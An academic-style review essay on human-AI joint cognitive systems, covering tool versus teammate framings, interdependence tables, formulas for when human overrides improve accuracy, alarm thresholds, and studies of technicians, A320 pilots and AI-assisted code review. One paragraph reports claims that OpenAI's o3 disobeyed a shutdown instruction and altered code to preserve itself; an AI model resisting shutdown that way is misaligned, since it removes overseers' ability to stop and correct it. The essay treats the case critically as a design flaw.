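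If a machine's status changes from moment to moment, nobody can settle it once for the whole machine, but somebody still has to decide when the machine takes over. Pilots obey the ground warning because people decided in advance that they should, and the definition of a joint system played no part in that decision. The objection is therefore right that a choice returns inside the system, but it returns as a series of smaller choices, such as whether the ward software may page the emergency team when the nurse has not responded for 15 minutes. A hospital can collect evidence on that question much more easily than on whether its software is a teammate.

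### Staff member and team player

Woods and his co-authors have used the vocabulary of both sides. In 1985, Woods distinguished two ideas of a consultant. Many expert systems were built on the idea that a consultant is someone or something people call in to solve a problem beyond their skill. On the joint view, a consultant is a source of information for the person solving the problem. "The human problem solver is in charge", he wrote, and the consultant works more like a staff member. He described the human's role as managing knowledge resources of varying power. Shneiderman could accept nearly all of this.

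Seventeen years later, Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, sounded more like Endsley. They argued that designers must make machine agents team players where poor performance could have grave consequences. They also argued that many joint systems perform adequately only because people are resourceful enough to cope with "uncommunicative and uncooperative machine agents", though people traditionally blame human error when such systems fail. They said designers must build in observability and directability from the beginning.

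Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) use the phrase "team player" in the title of their paper, *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. Lundberg and Johansson classify cognitive systems engineering among the approaches to "man-machine teaming", which they contrast with approaches descended from the Fitts list. A reader who expected the joint view to be separate from both the tool and teammate framings could reasonably feel misled.

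The two vocabularies conflict less than they seem. A staff member belongs to a team and also has a boss. People call a colleague a team player if she keeps others informed and changes course when they ask, whatever her rank. Woods can consistently want software that is easy to see into and redirect, with a person in charge of it.

One reason Woods gave for putting the human in charge is based on joint performance, so it belongs to the joint view. He cited research showing that when the machine controls the interaction, both the users and the whole system can do much worse. Better evidence could overturn that reason. But he also assumed that the human problem solver is responsible for the outcome, and he warned against leaving that person with authority only in name. This second reason concerns who will have to answer for a mistake, so it would stand even if the machine performed better without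 the human. Defenders of the tool framing rely on the same consideration.

Klein and colleagues write that parties to joint activity enter into a "Basic Compact", an agreement, often unspoken, to work toward shared goals and to keep their coordination from breaking down. Much of this can be built into the coupling between person and machine. If the ward software is about to stop scoring a patient because a sensor has failed, a designer can make it warn the nurse in advance, as a colleague who respected the agreement would. The commitment does not carry over, because software that stops without warning has a fault and has not let the nurse down as a colleague would have.

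### Two cognitive systems under one leader

Under the 1985 definition, as McCarthy reads it, people and AI systems can both be cognitive systems. That doesn't make them peers, just as a senior surgeon and a trainee are both doctors but the trainee doesn't decide when to operate. Still, the founders' use of one term for both makes it tempting to treat them as equals. Some researchers who took up the idea have come close to doing so, and have then had to add a rule that the human leads.

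Xu and Gao (2024), in *Applying HCAI in Developing Effective Human-AI Teaming*, define a human-AI team as a joint cognitive system in which two "cognitive agents" collaborate, one human and one artificial. They model both agents on Endsley's theory that people keep track of a situation by perceiving it, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. The agents work through a common interface and share awareness, goals, trust, decisions and control. Xu and Gao want this framework to promote AI as "a qualified teammate", unlike the conventional view of machines as tools. They concede that present AI is far from meeting the criteria for an effective teammate and call for more work to support and validate the idea.

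Hollnagel and Woods refused to break the joint system into parts and objected to treating the mind as an information processor. Xu and Gao keep the claim that performance depends on how well the parts work together, but they build the system from two information processors, a human and an AI whose structure is copied from the human's. Shneiderman feared that the word "teammate" would lead designers to copy the human structure.

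Xu and Gao base the human's authority on human-centred AI, an approach that gives priority to people's needs, values and control, rather than on anything they say about joint cognitive systems. Human-centred AI is the "umbrella" over their framework, and under it humans lead the team and keep ultimate authority. This is their answer to critics such as Shneiderman who fear that the teaming idea will make people lose control of AI. However, someone could remove human-centred AI and leave the rest of the framework intact.

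Their treatment of driving illustrates the difficulty. They criticise the standard six-level scale of automated driving for emphasising what the vehicle can do and for dividing the work in two between driver and car. They propose "codriving", in which the two share responsibilities and the driver no longer has the tiring job of supervising. They also want the human to lead at least up to the fourth level and to be the final controller in an emergency, even at the fifth, where a remote operator might step in. It is not clear how this human control fits with codriving. If the car begins to swerve and the driver has half a second to object, her final authority may be the kind that Woods described in 1985, which exists in principle but cannot be used.

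Later versions keep both elements. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, includes a table comparing older machines with AI systems. The machine's role changes from a tool to a potential collaborator, and trust changes from one-way to two-way, but for both, humans must be the ultimate decision-makers. Xu intends this rule as a safeguard. It also favours the dissolving argument, because it suggests that a machine can be relabelled from tool to collaborator without changing the rule about who decides.

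*Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a review written mostly in Chinese, is more explicit about equality. It describes humans and AI as partners of equal cognitive standing, but in the same passage it calls for human leadership and gives the human the final right to decide. In its account of collaboration, people lead by supervising, while AI practises "transformational leadership", a management term for leaders who develop the abilities of those around them. Equal ability is compatible with unequal authority, as when a judge consults an expert who knows more than she does. But Gao and colleagues do not show that the pair performs better when the human has the last word.

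They also think that events have refuted the tool framing. They cite reports from May 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had disobeyed a shutdown instruction and altered code, and they argue that the traditional view of an algorithm as a tool fails as soon as it disobeys orders in order to preserve itself. This argument is too quick, because a machine that does not stop on command has poor directability, and its designers need to fix that whether they see it as a defective instrument or a disobedient partner.

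Their proposals for particular machines depend much less on equality. Their display for automated cars shows the driver what the system has perceived, how it interprets the scene and what it predicts. They report that a better understanding between driver and system helped drivers adjust their trust to conditions such as traffic density. For single-pilot airliners, they ask for systems that the pilot can predict and ultimately control, working with a ground station. An engineer could build all of this without deciding whether the car or the cockpit is an equal partner.

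### Describing the work without the labels

If Gao and colleagues' displays can do without the language of partnership, it may be possible to design a whole task without it. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, developed a method that comes close, although they did not set out to avoid the labels. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) described machines that would work "less like tools and more like teammates". *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) criticized words such as "teamwork" and "collaboration" as too abstract to guide engineers. Theories of teamwork tend to list good qualities, such as clear roles and effective communication, and leave the engineer to work out what they mean for an interface or a control program.

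They had also tried systems that change the division of tasks while running. The main difficulty was knowing what to change and when, because it is hard to predict how a change will affect the whole system. This led them to study interdependence between the parties. They define capacity as the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that one party needs to do an activity competently alone. A party that lacks any of these is dependent. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that two or more parties rely on to manage dependencies in joint activity. A dependency is "hard" if the activity cannot go ahead unless someone meets it, and "soft" if meeting it is optional but would improve the activity.

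The definition of interdependence does not mention whether the parties are tools or teammates. Johnson and colleagues illustrate it with a train, in which the engine supplies the power and a cargo car supplies the space. The two are interdependent as long as the activity is moving cargo, but nobody would call either a teammate. Their example of a blind person with a guide dog shows how one relationship can create another. The dog leads because the person cannot see, so the person now needs to be able to control where the dog goes.

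Engineers can record such relationships in an interdependence analysis table. The table below covers an invented night shift in which one nurse cares for 12 patients using software that calculates each patient's risk of deteriorating and can page the hospital's emergency team.

| Part of the task | Who lacks a capacity | Dependency | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching 12 patients at once | The nurse, who can only be at one bed | Hard | She can see when the software last scored each patient and whether a sensor has come loose |
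| Telling real deterioration from a misleading score | The software, which has no data on how the patient looks | Hard | She can see which measurements raised the score, and can enter what she finds at the bedside |
| Choosing whom to see first | Neither | Soft | She can see the software's ranking and change it |
| Paging the emergency team | Neither, unless the nurse is busy | Soft | She can see when the software will page the team, and can page sooner, postpone the page or cancel it |

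The last column lists requirements for observability and directability, and for predictability, which Johnson and colleagues add to the other two. An engineer can build and test each of them, for example by checking whether the nurse can see when the software will page the team. The last row also repeats the pattern of the guide dog. Once the hospital lets the software page the team as a backup, the nurse needs to know when it will do so, which she didn't need to know when only she could page.

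The table does not show when each thing happens, and timing is where many of these designs would fail. Lundberg and Johansson developed the Joint Control Framework for this purpose. The analyst first decides which processes and people to include. Next, she works out how abstract the exchanges between them are, using a scale of six levels:

- Level 1, physical: the properties of particular objects.
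- Level 2, implementations: who or what will carry out a function, and when.
- Level 3, generic: general plans and typical patterns.
- Level 4, values: calculations and trade-offs.
- Level 5, effects: overall goals.
- Level 6, frames: what kind of situation this is.

A lever that sets a vehicle's speed works at level 1, but the same lever would work at level 4 if it set how the automation balances two goals. Finally, the analyst plots the episode over time in a notation called the Score, which marks when the operator can receive information (a perception point), choose (a decision point) or affect the process (an action point). Lundberg and Johansson call these the places where the system is actually joined. These points give a definite meaning to "coupling", which is otherwise the vaguest word in the dissolving argument.

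The next table uses the same night shift. The patient in bed 7 had an operation the day before. The software pages the emergency team 15 minutes after a high score unless the nurse postpones or cancels the page.

| Time | Point | Level | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Perception | 4, values | The nurse's phone shows a high score for bed 7 and a 15-minute countdown |
| 02:02 | Perception | 1, physical | She opens the measurements and finds fast breathing and low oxygen |
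| 02:03 | Decision | 2, implementations | She will finish at bed 3 before going to bed 7 |
| 02:08 | Perception | 6, frames | The patient is confused, and she recognises a probable severe infection |
| 02:09 | Decision | 3, generic | She chooses the ward's standard plan for such infections |
| 02:10 | Action | 2, implementations | She pages the emergency team, five minutes before the software would have done so |

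At 02:00, the software alerts the nurse to a patient she was not thinking about. Two minutes later, she consults it as she would an instrument. If she had been unable to leave bed 3, it would have acted in her place at 02:15. Anyone calling the software a tool or a teammate would have to change the label twice in 15 minutes, and neither change would alter any row of the table.

The table does help a hospital decide how long the countdown should be. The nurse needed 10 minutes after the alert to make a well-founded call. With a 5-minute countdown, the software would have paged the team before she saw the patient, and every misleading score on a busy night could bring doctors to a bed that nobody had checked. With a 40-minute countdown, a patient whose nurse was detained elsewhere would wait until 02:40. The hospital can time its nurses, count the misleading scores and choose a number in between.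 It can also find out whether the nurse would have gone to bed 7 sooner if the 02:00 alert had shown the measurements, which she had to open herself two minutes later.

There is less evidence that these methods produce better systems. Lundberg and Johansson illustrate their framework with one episode from an air traffic control tower simulator and one procedure from a design for managing drone traffic. These examples show that the framework can describe such cases, but not that designers who use it do better. Johnson and colleagues illustrate theirs with their own entry in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA. The contest compared whole teams with different programmers and software, so a good result could not be credited to the method alone.

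The methods also require someone to supply the rules about authority. In the night-shift example, the nurse can cancel the software's page, but the analysis would be just as complete if the hospital reserved that power for a doctor or gave it to nobody. Johnson and colleagues include authority among the relationships they study, along with delegation and rules that permit or prohibit an action, but recording a rule does not justify it. The hospital could find a justification by trying each arrangement and comparing the results. If it gave the nurse the power only because she holds the licence, it would be relying on the tool framing, even though the word "tool" appears in neither table.

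## Calculations of when a person and a machine do better together

Letting the nurse cancel the software's page helps when she stops a mistaken page and hurts when she stops a correct one, so whether she should have that power depends partly on how often she does each. Woods raised the same issue in 1985 about his hypothetical computer consultant, the expert system whose user supplies the data and then accepts or overrides the answer.

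### The person as a filter

Woods expected that this pair would probably do no better than the machine alone and might do worse. The machine solves the problem, so the user can improve accuracy only by rejecting its bad answers, and Woods doubted that the user was in a good position to do that. The user might notice that an answer looks odd for this type of problem, or remember that the machine usually goes wrong in this situation. Both take experience, and the display could be misleading. Programs of the time often attached a confidence value to each possible diagnosis. These values were usually good only for ranking the diagnoses, but they were displayed as if the sizes of the differences between them were also meaningful.

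Woods quoted a 1984 description of the problem in circuit design, where an experienced designer had to either let the machine do all the work or do it all himself. If the machine left five wires unconnected, he had to rethink the whole problem to fix the layout, because he didn't know why the program had put anything where it did.

A careful user could solve every problem herself and compare her answer with the machine's. Woods called this arrangement redundant rather than diverse, by analogy with equipment reliability. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) illustrates the difference with X-ray screening for breast cancer. Redundancy is the benefit of doing a task twice when errors are random, since someone who overlooks a spot through a lapse of attention may well notice it the second time. Diversity is the benefit of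 combining two parties who find different cases hard. A program that was especially good at finding the cancers people tend to miss could be very useful even if it was much worse at finding the others.

Woods thought redundancy, in which the user and the machine both solve the whole problem, might suit problems caused by human inconsistency or forgetfulness, but he listed its overuse among designers' mistakes. The user and the machine usually have different, partly overlapping expertise, and redundancy makes little use of the difference. He also asked whether a ready-made answer would narrow the user's thinking, since people who fix on one explanation tend to stop considering others too early.

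### When overriding pays

A little algebra makes Woods's verbal argument more precise. Suppose the machine is right with probability p. The person overrides a wrong answer with probability h and a right one with probability f. After overriding, she solves the problem herself and is right with probability q, which includes the times she returns to the answer she had rejected.

The pair can get a case right in three ways. She leaves a right answer alone, with probability p(1 − f). She overrides a right answer but solves the problem correctly anyway, with probability pfq. Or she overrides a wrong answer and solves the problem correctly, with probability (1 − p)hq. Adding these together gives:

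pair's accuracy = p + (1 − p)hq − pf(1 − q)

The pair therefore beats the machine only if:

(1 − p)hq > pf(1 − q)

The left side is the share of cases in which she corrects a wrong answer, and the right side is the share in which she changes a right answer to a wrong one.

To illustrate with invented rates, suppose she overrides half of the machine's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones, and is right 60% of the time when she does. If the machine is right in 70 cases out of 100, she corrects 9 of its 30 wrong answers and changes 2.8 of its 70 right answers to wrong ones, so the pair is right in 76.2 cases. If the hospital buys a machine that is right in 90 cases out of 100 and her rates stay the same, she corrects 3 answers and makes 3.6 wrong. The pair is then right in 89.4 cases, slightly fewer than the machine alone.

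A better machine makes the test harder to pass because it gives her fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to spoil. Rearranging the condition shows how much harder:

h/f > p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)/q

The person in the illustration is five times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. For her to improve the result, that ratio has to exceed about 1.6 when the machine is right 70% of the time, 6 when it is right 90% of the time, and 66 when it is right 99% of the time. With a ratio of five, she stops adding anything once the machine is right about 88% of the time. Even if she overrode every wrong answer, she could reach 66 only by also overriding far fewer right ones.

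Her ability at the task matters a great deal. If she were right 90% of the time after overriding, she and the 90% machine would together score 93.6%. This makes Woods's worry about fading skill more serious, because as q falls she corrects fewer of the machine's wrong answers and replaces more of its right answers with wrong ones.

Woods feared that a user with authority only in name would fall into the habit of accepting everything or rejecting everything. These habits are the extremes of the formula. If she accepts everything, h and f are both 0 and the pair scores p, the same as the machine alone. If she rejects everything, h and f are both 1 and the pair scores q, the same as she would alone.

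The condition also applies to laws and guidelines that call for human oversight of high-risk AI. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse such oversight as a problem of detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs, and argue that it requires both reliable detection of errors and effective intervention. In the filter condition, h and f describe the detection and q describes the intervention. A rule that only gives someone the power to override the system does not guarantee either of these.

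The 90% machine is a difficult case for supporters of the joint view. Woods wanted the human problem solver to be in charge, but if only joint performance matters, this person should lose her power to override. Supporters could argue that she should keep it because she is responsible for the outcome, but that argument doesn't rest on joint performance. They could also blame the way the work is divided, and a second illustration supports them. Suppose the machine can identify the fifth of cases on which it is weakest. It is right on 60% of those and 97.5% of the rest, so it is still right 90% of the time overall. If she reviews only the weak fifth, and her rates hold up on those harder cases, the pair scores 91.9%. The person and the machine haven't changed, so the gain comes from choosing which cases she sees. This depends on the machine being able to recognise its weak cases.

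### Errors in common

A pair is more likely to do well if both members look for the same thing and either can raise the alarm, because it then fails only when both miss it. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents in a critique of LabSafety Bench, a test by Zhou and colleagues of how well AI models handle laboratory safety. Zhou and colleagues concluded that current models are unsafe to deploy in laboratories because they identify no more than 70% of hazards. Radpour objects that this treats the AI as if it worked alone. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards, an AI spots 70%, and their misses are unrelated, then both miss only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of hazards. If the researcher is tired on a night shift and spots only 50%, the pair spots 85%, which is a larger gain for the researcher.

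These are projections, and the multiplication is valid only if the misses really are unrelated. One reason to expect that they mostly are, according to Radpour, is that a language model does not get tired or become used to rule-breaking after months of routine work. Radpour also says the most dangerous situation is when errors become correlated, for example because people defer uncritically to the AI. But errors can be correlated without any deference, because some hazards are hard for everyone to spot. Both the researcher and a model trained on human writing may miss a hazard that nobody has written about. If the AI missed every hazard the researcher missed, the pair would miss 20% of hazards, the same as the researcher alone.

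Strigini and colleagues express this with an extra term:

chance that both miss = (machine's miss rate × person's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the researcher and the AI tend to find the same cases hard. Suppose that half the hazards are plain and half are obscure. The researcher misses 10% of the plain ones and 30% of the obscure ones, while the AI misses 10% and 50%. Their average miss rates are still 20% and 30%, but together they miss 1% of the plain hazards and 15% of the obscure ones, or 8% overall. The covariance is the 2 points above 6%, the product of their average miss rates. If the AI were strong where the researcher was weak, the covariance would be negative and the pair would miss fewer than 6%.

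Strigini and colleagues doubted that anyone could easily estimate the covariance, or that people reading X-rays search independently of the program's marks, so they built a second model in which the reader's chance of missing a cancer depends on whether the program marked it. In their example, which uses made-up but realistic rates, nine in ten cancers are easy cases. The program fails to mark 7% of these, and the reader misses 14% of those it marks and 18% of those it doesn't. The program fails to mark 41% of the difficult cancers, and the reader misses 40% of the marked ones and 90% of the unmarked ones. They then asked what would happen if the program's failures on one kind of case fell to a tenth. The table adds the program's own miss rates and a perfect program, both calculated from their figures.

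| Program | Cancers the program misses | Cancers the pair misses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Improved tenfold on easy cases | 4.7% | 18.7% |
| Improved tenfold on difficult cases | 6.7% | 17.1% |
| Perfect | 0% | 16.6% |

A hospital that tested the two improved programs without a reader would buy the one that was better on easy cases, which is the worse one to pair with a reader. Readers find most easy cancers without the program's help, so extra marks there hardly help. Even with a perfect program, the reader would still miss one cancer in six, because a reader can dismiss a marked spot as harmless, and only a change in the reader's performance could lower that figure.

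Such figures may be a poor guide to where a program needs improving. If readers miss a much larger share of the unmarked cancers in a group than of the marked ones, the marks may be helping them. But the group may also mix cancers that both reader and program find with cancers that both miss, in which case more marks would change little. Strigini and colleagues warn that telling these two explanations apart could take a larger trial and might not be feasible.

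### A sensitive alarm and a busy person

The X-ray example counts only missed cancers, and Radpour's calculation counts only missed hazards. Radpour regards a false positive as "an operational friction" and a missed hazard as a catastrophe. By that measure, an AI that flagged everything would score perfectly. But someone has to check what it flags, and Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed what happens when that person is busy.

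In Sorkin and Woods's model, which applies to factories, cockpits and power plants, the alarm and the person are both imperfect detectors that receive partly the same noisy evidence. Each has a sensitivity, or how well it distinguishes real events from everything else. The alarm also has a threshold, or how much evidence it needs before it sounds. Designers usually set the threshold to give the alarm the best detection and false-alarm rates by itself. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best for the pair, and that designers could gain a lot by taking the person's workload into account.

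The following figures illustrate their point but do not come from their paper. A hospital monitors 1,000 patients overnight from a central desk, and 20 of them are deteriorating. Software gives each patient a score. Scores average 0 for stable patients and 2 for deteriorating ones, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, so here it is 2.

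With a threshold of 0.5, the alarm sounds for 93.3% of the deteriorating patients, or 18.7 of the 20 on average. It also sounds for 30.9% of the 980 stable patients, which makes 321 alarms in all. With a threshold of 1.5, it catches 13.8 deteriorating patients and sounds 79 times. One common measure, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, is 62.5 points at both thresholds. A hospital that worried most about failing to detect deteriorating patients would choose the lower one.

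Suppose the nurse at the desk can check 100 alarms a night, takes them in no particular order, and confirms 90% of the real cases she checks. At the lower threshold she checks fewer than a third of the alarms, and the pair catches 5.2 patients. At the higher threshold she checks every alarm, and the pair catches 12.4. The table shows the results for more thresholds and different amounts of time.

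| Threshold | Caught by the alarm, of 20 | Total alarms | Caught by the pair: 40 checks | 100 checks | 400 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.7 | 321 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 16.8 |
| 1.0 | 16.8 | 172 | 3.5 | 8.8 | 15.1 |
| 1.5 | 13.8 | 79 | 6.3 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| 2.0 | 10.0 | 32 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

The alarm by itself scores highest, 68.3 points, at a threshold of 1.0, but that threshold is not the best in any of the last three columns. The alarm that misses half the deteriorating patients works best with the nurse when she has time for 40 checks and worst when she has time for 400. The supplier therefore cannot choose the right threshold without knowing how many alarms the ward can handle.

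Woods concluded from this work that an alarm is more useful when people treat it as evidence to weigh, like testimony, than as a verdict to accept or reject. The hospital could also keep the low threshold and show the nurse the scores. If she checked the 100 patients with the highest scores, the pair would catch 13.3 patients instead of 5.2, with the same software and workload.

Experiments with graded alarms have been less encouraging. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a simulated flying task while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course. An alarm with three levels was no better than one with two. But the pilots never had more than four aircraft on the screen, whereas the gain in the ward illustration comes from sorting a long queue.

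Pilots in their experiment were also more accurate and flew better with an alarm that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that made the two errors equally often. But more than half of the aircraft in that experiment were on a collision course, so 42 of the 58 alarms in the two-level version were genuine. On the ward, with a threshold of 0.5, only about one alarm in 17 is genuine. False alarms do much less harm when real events are common, so the experiment is a poor guide to monitoring for rare events.

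### Rates that do not stay fixed

The formulas treat a person's rates as fixed, but a new machine may change them. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) describe how this can happen in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* A tool designed to miss less usually gives more false prompts. Dealing with those takes time and attention, so the person searches the rest of the evidence less thoroughly and may do worse even on cases where the tool is right, without having trusted it too much. She may also start to require stronger evidence when the tool gives no prompt. An X-ray reader who would once have recalled a patient for a borderline spot may wait to see whether the program marks it.

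Strigini and colleagues accept that their model is a good guide only to small changes in the machine. They add that both cancers and the program's misses are rare in screening, so readers may see too few misses to notice an improvement and become less careful. This is a reasonable defence of the model for screening, but it does not apply to the code reviewer, who sees the agent's mistakes every day and will adjust to them.

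The formulas also cannot show how well people combine their own judgement with a machine's. Robinson and Sorkin's influential 1985 model assumes that a person needs less evidence to say yes after the machine has said yes, and more after it has said no. Studies have found that people do shift this way, but less than they should. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) compared seven such models with what people did when judging whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time.

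Suppose someone is right 80% of the time without help, and her errors are unrelated to the aid's. If she always followed the aid, she would be right 93% of the time. Weighing her evidence and the aid's perfectly would raise that to about 95.5%, a gain of only 2.5 points, while flipping a coin whenever they disagreed would lower it to 86.5%, a loss of 6.5 points. Bartlett and McCarley found that people performed most like the two least efficient of the seven models, and did about equally well whether the aid gave a plain answer or also indicated the strength of its evidence.

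All of these calculations apply only to cases with a right answer, usually yes or no, and much work doesn't consist of such cases. A change to a program can fix the fault it was meant to fix and still make the program harder to maintain, and two reviewers might reasonably disagree about whether to accept it. The better advisory meetings that Alty and Coombs observed fit even less well, because the user and the adviser spent them working out what the problem was, and until they had done that there was no answer that could be right with probability p.

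The calculations also treat each case separately, so they leave out changes in the person's skill. A reviewer who wrongly rejects a change may learn why it was correct and judge the next one better, but she may also lose practice. In the first illustration, the person raised accuracy from the machine's 70% to 76.2%. If solving fewer problems herself lowered her accuracy after overriding from 60% to 40%, the pair would score 71.8%, and her contribution would fall from 6.2 points to 1.8. Bartlett and McCarley's first experiment lasted about 45 minutes per person, too short to reveal such a loss.

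## Observations of people working with automation and AI agents

The calculations are based on a fixed division of work between person and machine. People at work often depart from that division, and researchers learn how by watching them or studying the records they leave. The computer consultant that Woods described in 1985 was hypothetical, but in 1987 he and two colleagues published a study of technicians who worked with a real one.

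### Technicians and an expert system

*Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987) studied technicians who used an expert system to diagnose faults in electromechanical equipment. Like Woods's hypothetical consultant, the machine led each session and asked for data until it could offer a diagnosis. The technician only had to follow instructions and report the results.

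The cases did not go as the designers had planned. Some instructions left out details that the technicians had to supply. Some equipment was in an unusual condition, and some problems were beyond the machine's abilities. The technicians and the machine also made mistakes, and someone had to notice them and get the session back on course. Handling these problems took knowledge that the designers had not expected the technicians to use.

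Some technicians passively gathered whatever the machine requested, while others formed their own idea of the fault, judged whether each request made sense, and redirected the session when it went wrong. Roth and colleagues found that success depended on this active participation and concluded that the standard design was inadequate.

In the override formula, a person acts only after the machine has answered, so the formula leaves out the help an active technician gives earlier. The technician can improve the answer by taking the right measurement or by refusing to follow a useless line of questions. The machine's accuracy therefore depends partly on the technician, and nobody can measure it without deciding who will gather the data.

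The study covered a small group using a single machine. It also shares a weakness with Alty and Coombs's comparison of advisory meetings. Technicians who know the equipment well find it easier to take an active part, so their success may owe as much to their knowledge as to their approach. Whichever explanation is right, a design that treats every user as a data gatherer wastes the knowledge that some users have.

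### Pilots and the Airbus A320

Unlike the expert system, which could only ask and advise, the automation in an airliner also acts. Nadine Sarter and Woods studied how pilots understood the Airbus A320's automation, which has unusually high authority and autonomy. They published a pilot survey in 1997 and a simulator study in 2000, both under the main title *Team Play with a Powerful and Independent Agent*, which anticipates the "team player" language of Woods's later papers.

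An airliner's flight computer has several modes, each a different way of controlling height, speed or direction. The pilots select some modes, but the computer also changes mode without a new command, for example as the aircraft nears the altitude the pilots have set. Abbreviations on a display indicate the change. Diagrams of the logic behind such changes typically run to dozens of pages, largely because they cover conditions that rarely arise. A pilot who has lost track of the mode expects the aircraft to do one thing and sees it do another. Researchers call this an automation surprise.

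Earlier studies had found such surprises on an older generation of automated airliners. Sarter and Woods surveyed A320 pilots about surprises they had experienced, how they monitored the automation, and what they thought of the aircraft's distinctive flight controls. In many airliners, the thrust levers move when the automation changes engine power, and the two pilots' control columns move together. On the A320, the automation does not move the levers, and the two sidesticks move independently. A pilot therefore cannot feel what the computer or the other pilot is doing and has to read it from a display.

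A survey can collect reports of more surprises than an observer would see on ordinary flights. But pilots cannot report automation behavior they did not notice, and their answers may repeat what colleagues say about automated aircraft as well as describe their own experience. The 2000 study avoided both problems by putting experienced A320 pilots through a full simulated flight, where researchers could compare what the automation did with what the pilots noticed.

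Sarter and Woods found that pilots still lost track of modes and were surprised by the automation on the more advanced A320. There were also more opportunities for pilots to step in late, or not at all, when the automation did something unwanted. They thought this might be because the system was more autonomous and its functions more closely coupled. Pilots using simpler automation typically err by giving the wrong command, but A320 pilots could also err by failing to notice when the automation did something nobody had just commanded.

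Sarter and Woods treated poor mode awareness as a breakdown in coordination and did not blame the pilots alone. The A320's automation had some of a teammate's independence, but it gave the pilots about as much information as an instrument would. A human co-pilot who decided to level off early would normally mention it. Engineers could give the automation less freedom or make it indicate more clearly what it will do next. The studies cannot show which would work, because every pilot described or flew the same basic design.

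### The whole cockpit as the unit

Sarter and Woods learned about the cockpit mainly through its pilots. In *A socio-technical analysis of functional properties in a joint cognitive system*, Adriaensen, Patriarca and colleagues (2019) analysed the whole cockpit of an older airliner, the DC-9, during one phase of flight. They used Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which describes work as a network of functions. For each function, the analyst records what starts it, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what resources it uses, what regulates it and how much time it has. The analyst can then trace how variation in one function spreads to others.

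Analysts usually treat the pilots as agents and the instruments as a medium that carries information to them. Adriaensen and colleagues also treated aircraft systems and artefacts as agents, each with its own functions, and followed the information as it changed form between and within agents. For instance, something heard may become something seen, and an approximate meaning may become a distance on a dial.

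A movable marker on the rim of an airspeed dial lets pilots judge their speed by distance on the dial. Once a pilot has set the marker at the lowest safe speed for landing, the crew only has to see whether the needle is getting close to it, without remembering the figure or doing a subtraction.

If the crew starts from a wrong figure for the aircraft's weight, the table gives a wrong speed, a pilot sets the marker accurately at that speed, and both pilots then watch the needle carefully. A study of the pilots' attention would find no problem, but an analysis of the whole cockpit would show that the marker, the table and both pilots all depend on one figure that is not checked after the first step. Adriaensen and colleagues offer their model as a way to understand how such effects spread and what weaknesses the parts of a cockpit share.

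The approach also lets an analyst begin without deciding whether an instrument is a tool or a teammate, because a marker and a flight computer go into the same diagram. This uses the word "agent" very broadly, though. A flight computer could warn that the weight looks implausible, which a marker could not do, so the analyst still has to record what each agent can do. A map of how errors could spread also does not show how often they do.

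### Review in a company that doubled its output

Software companies keep records that let researchers count what people produce with AI and track what happens to it. Developers usually submit their work as pull requests, sets of proposed changes that colleagues can inspect before merging them into the main program.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company paid for commercial AI tools without limiting their use, so He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

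The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Part of that rise came from trends affecting everyone at the company. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for those trends month by month. Their main estimate was that developers produced 1.46 times as much after adopting AI. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12%, and the rest of the gain built up with continued use.

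They also checked whether developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. These are good reasons to believe that developers produced more code, but not that the code was more valuable.

Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The table shows how review changed over the study.

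| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

He and colleagues were studying productivity, so treating the developers, their AI tools and the reviewers as one joint system is an interpretation of their data. On that interpretation, the company sped up the developers' work and left the reviewers to handle the result. The invented reviewer, who needed more time per change than she had, made her reviews shorter and shorter. The real reviewers seem to have rationed their attention instead. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled.

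The amount of code merged without human review has grown more than the percentages suggest. If the 89% describes the same months as the starting point for volume, 11 of every 100 pull requests originally had no human review. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every original 100, and about 99 of them had no human review, nine times as many. The company's chosen measure, merged pull requests, could not show this increase.

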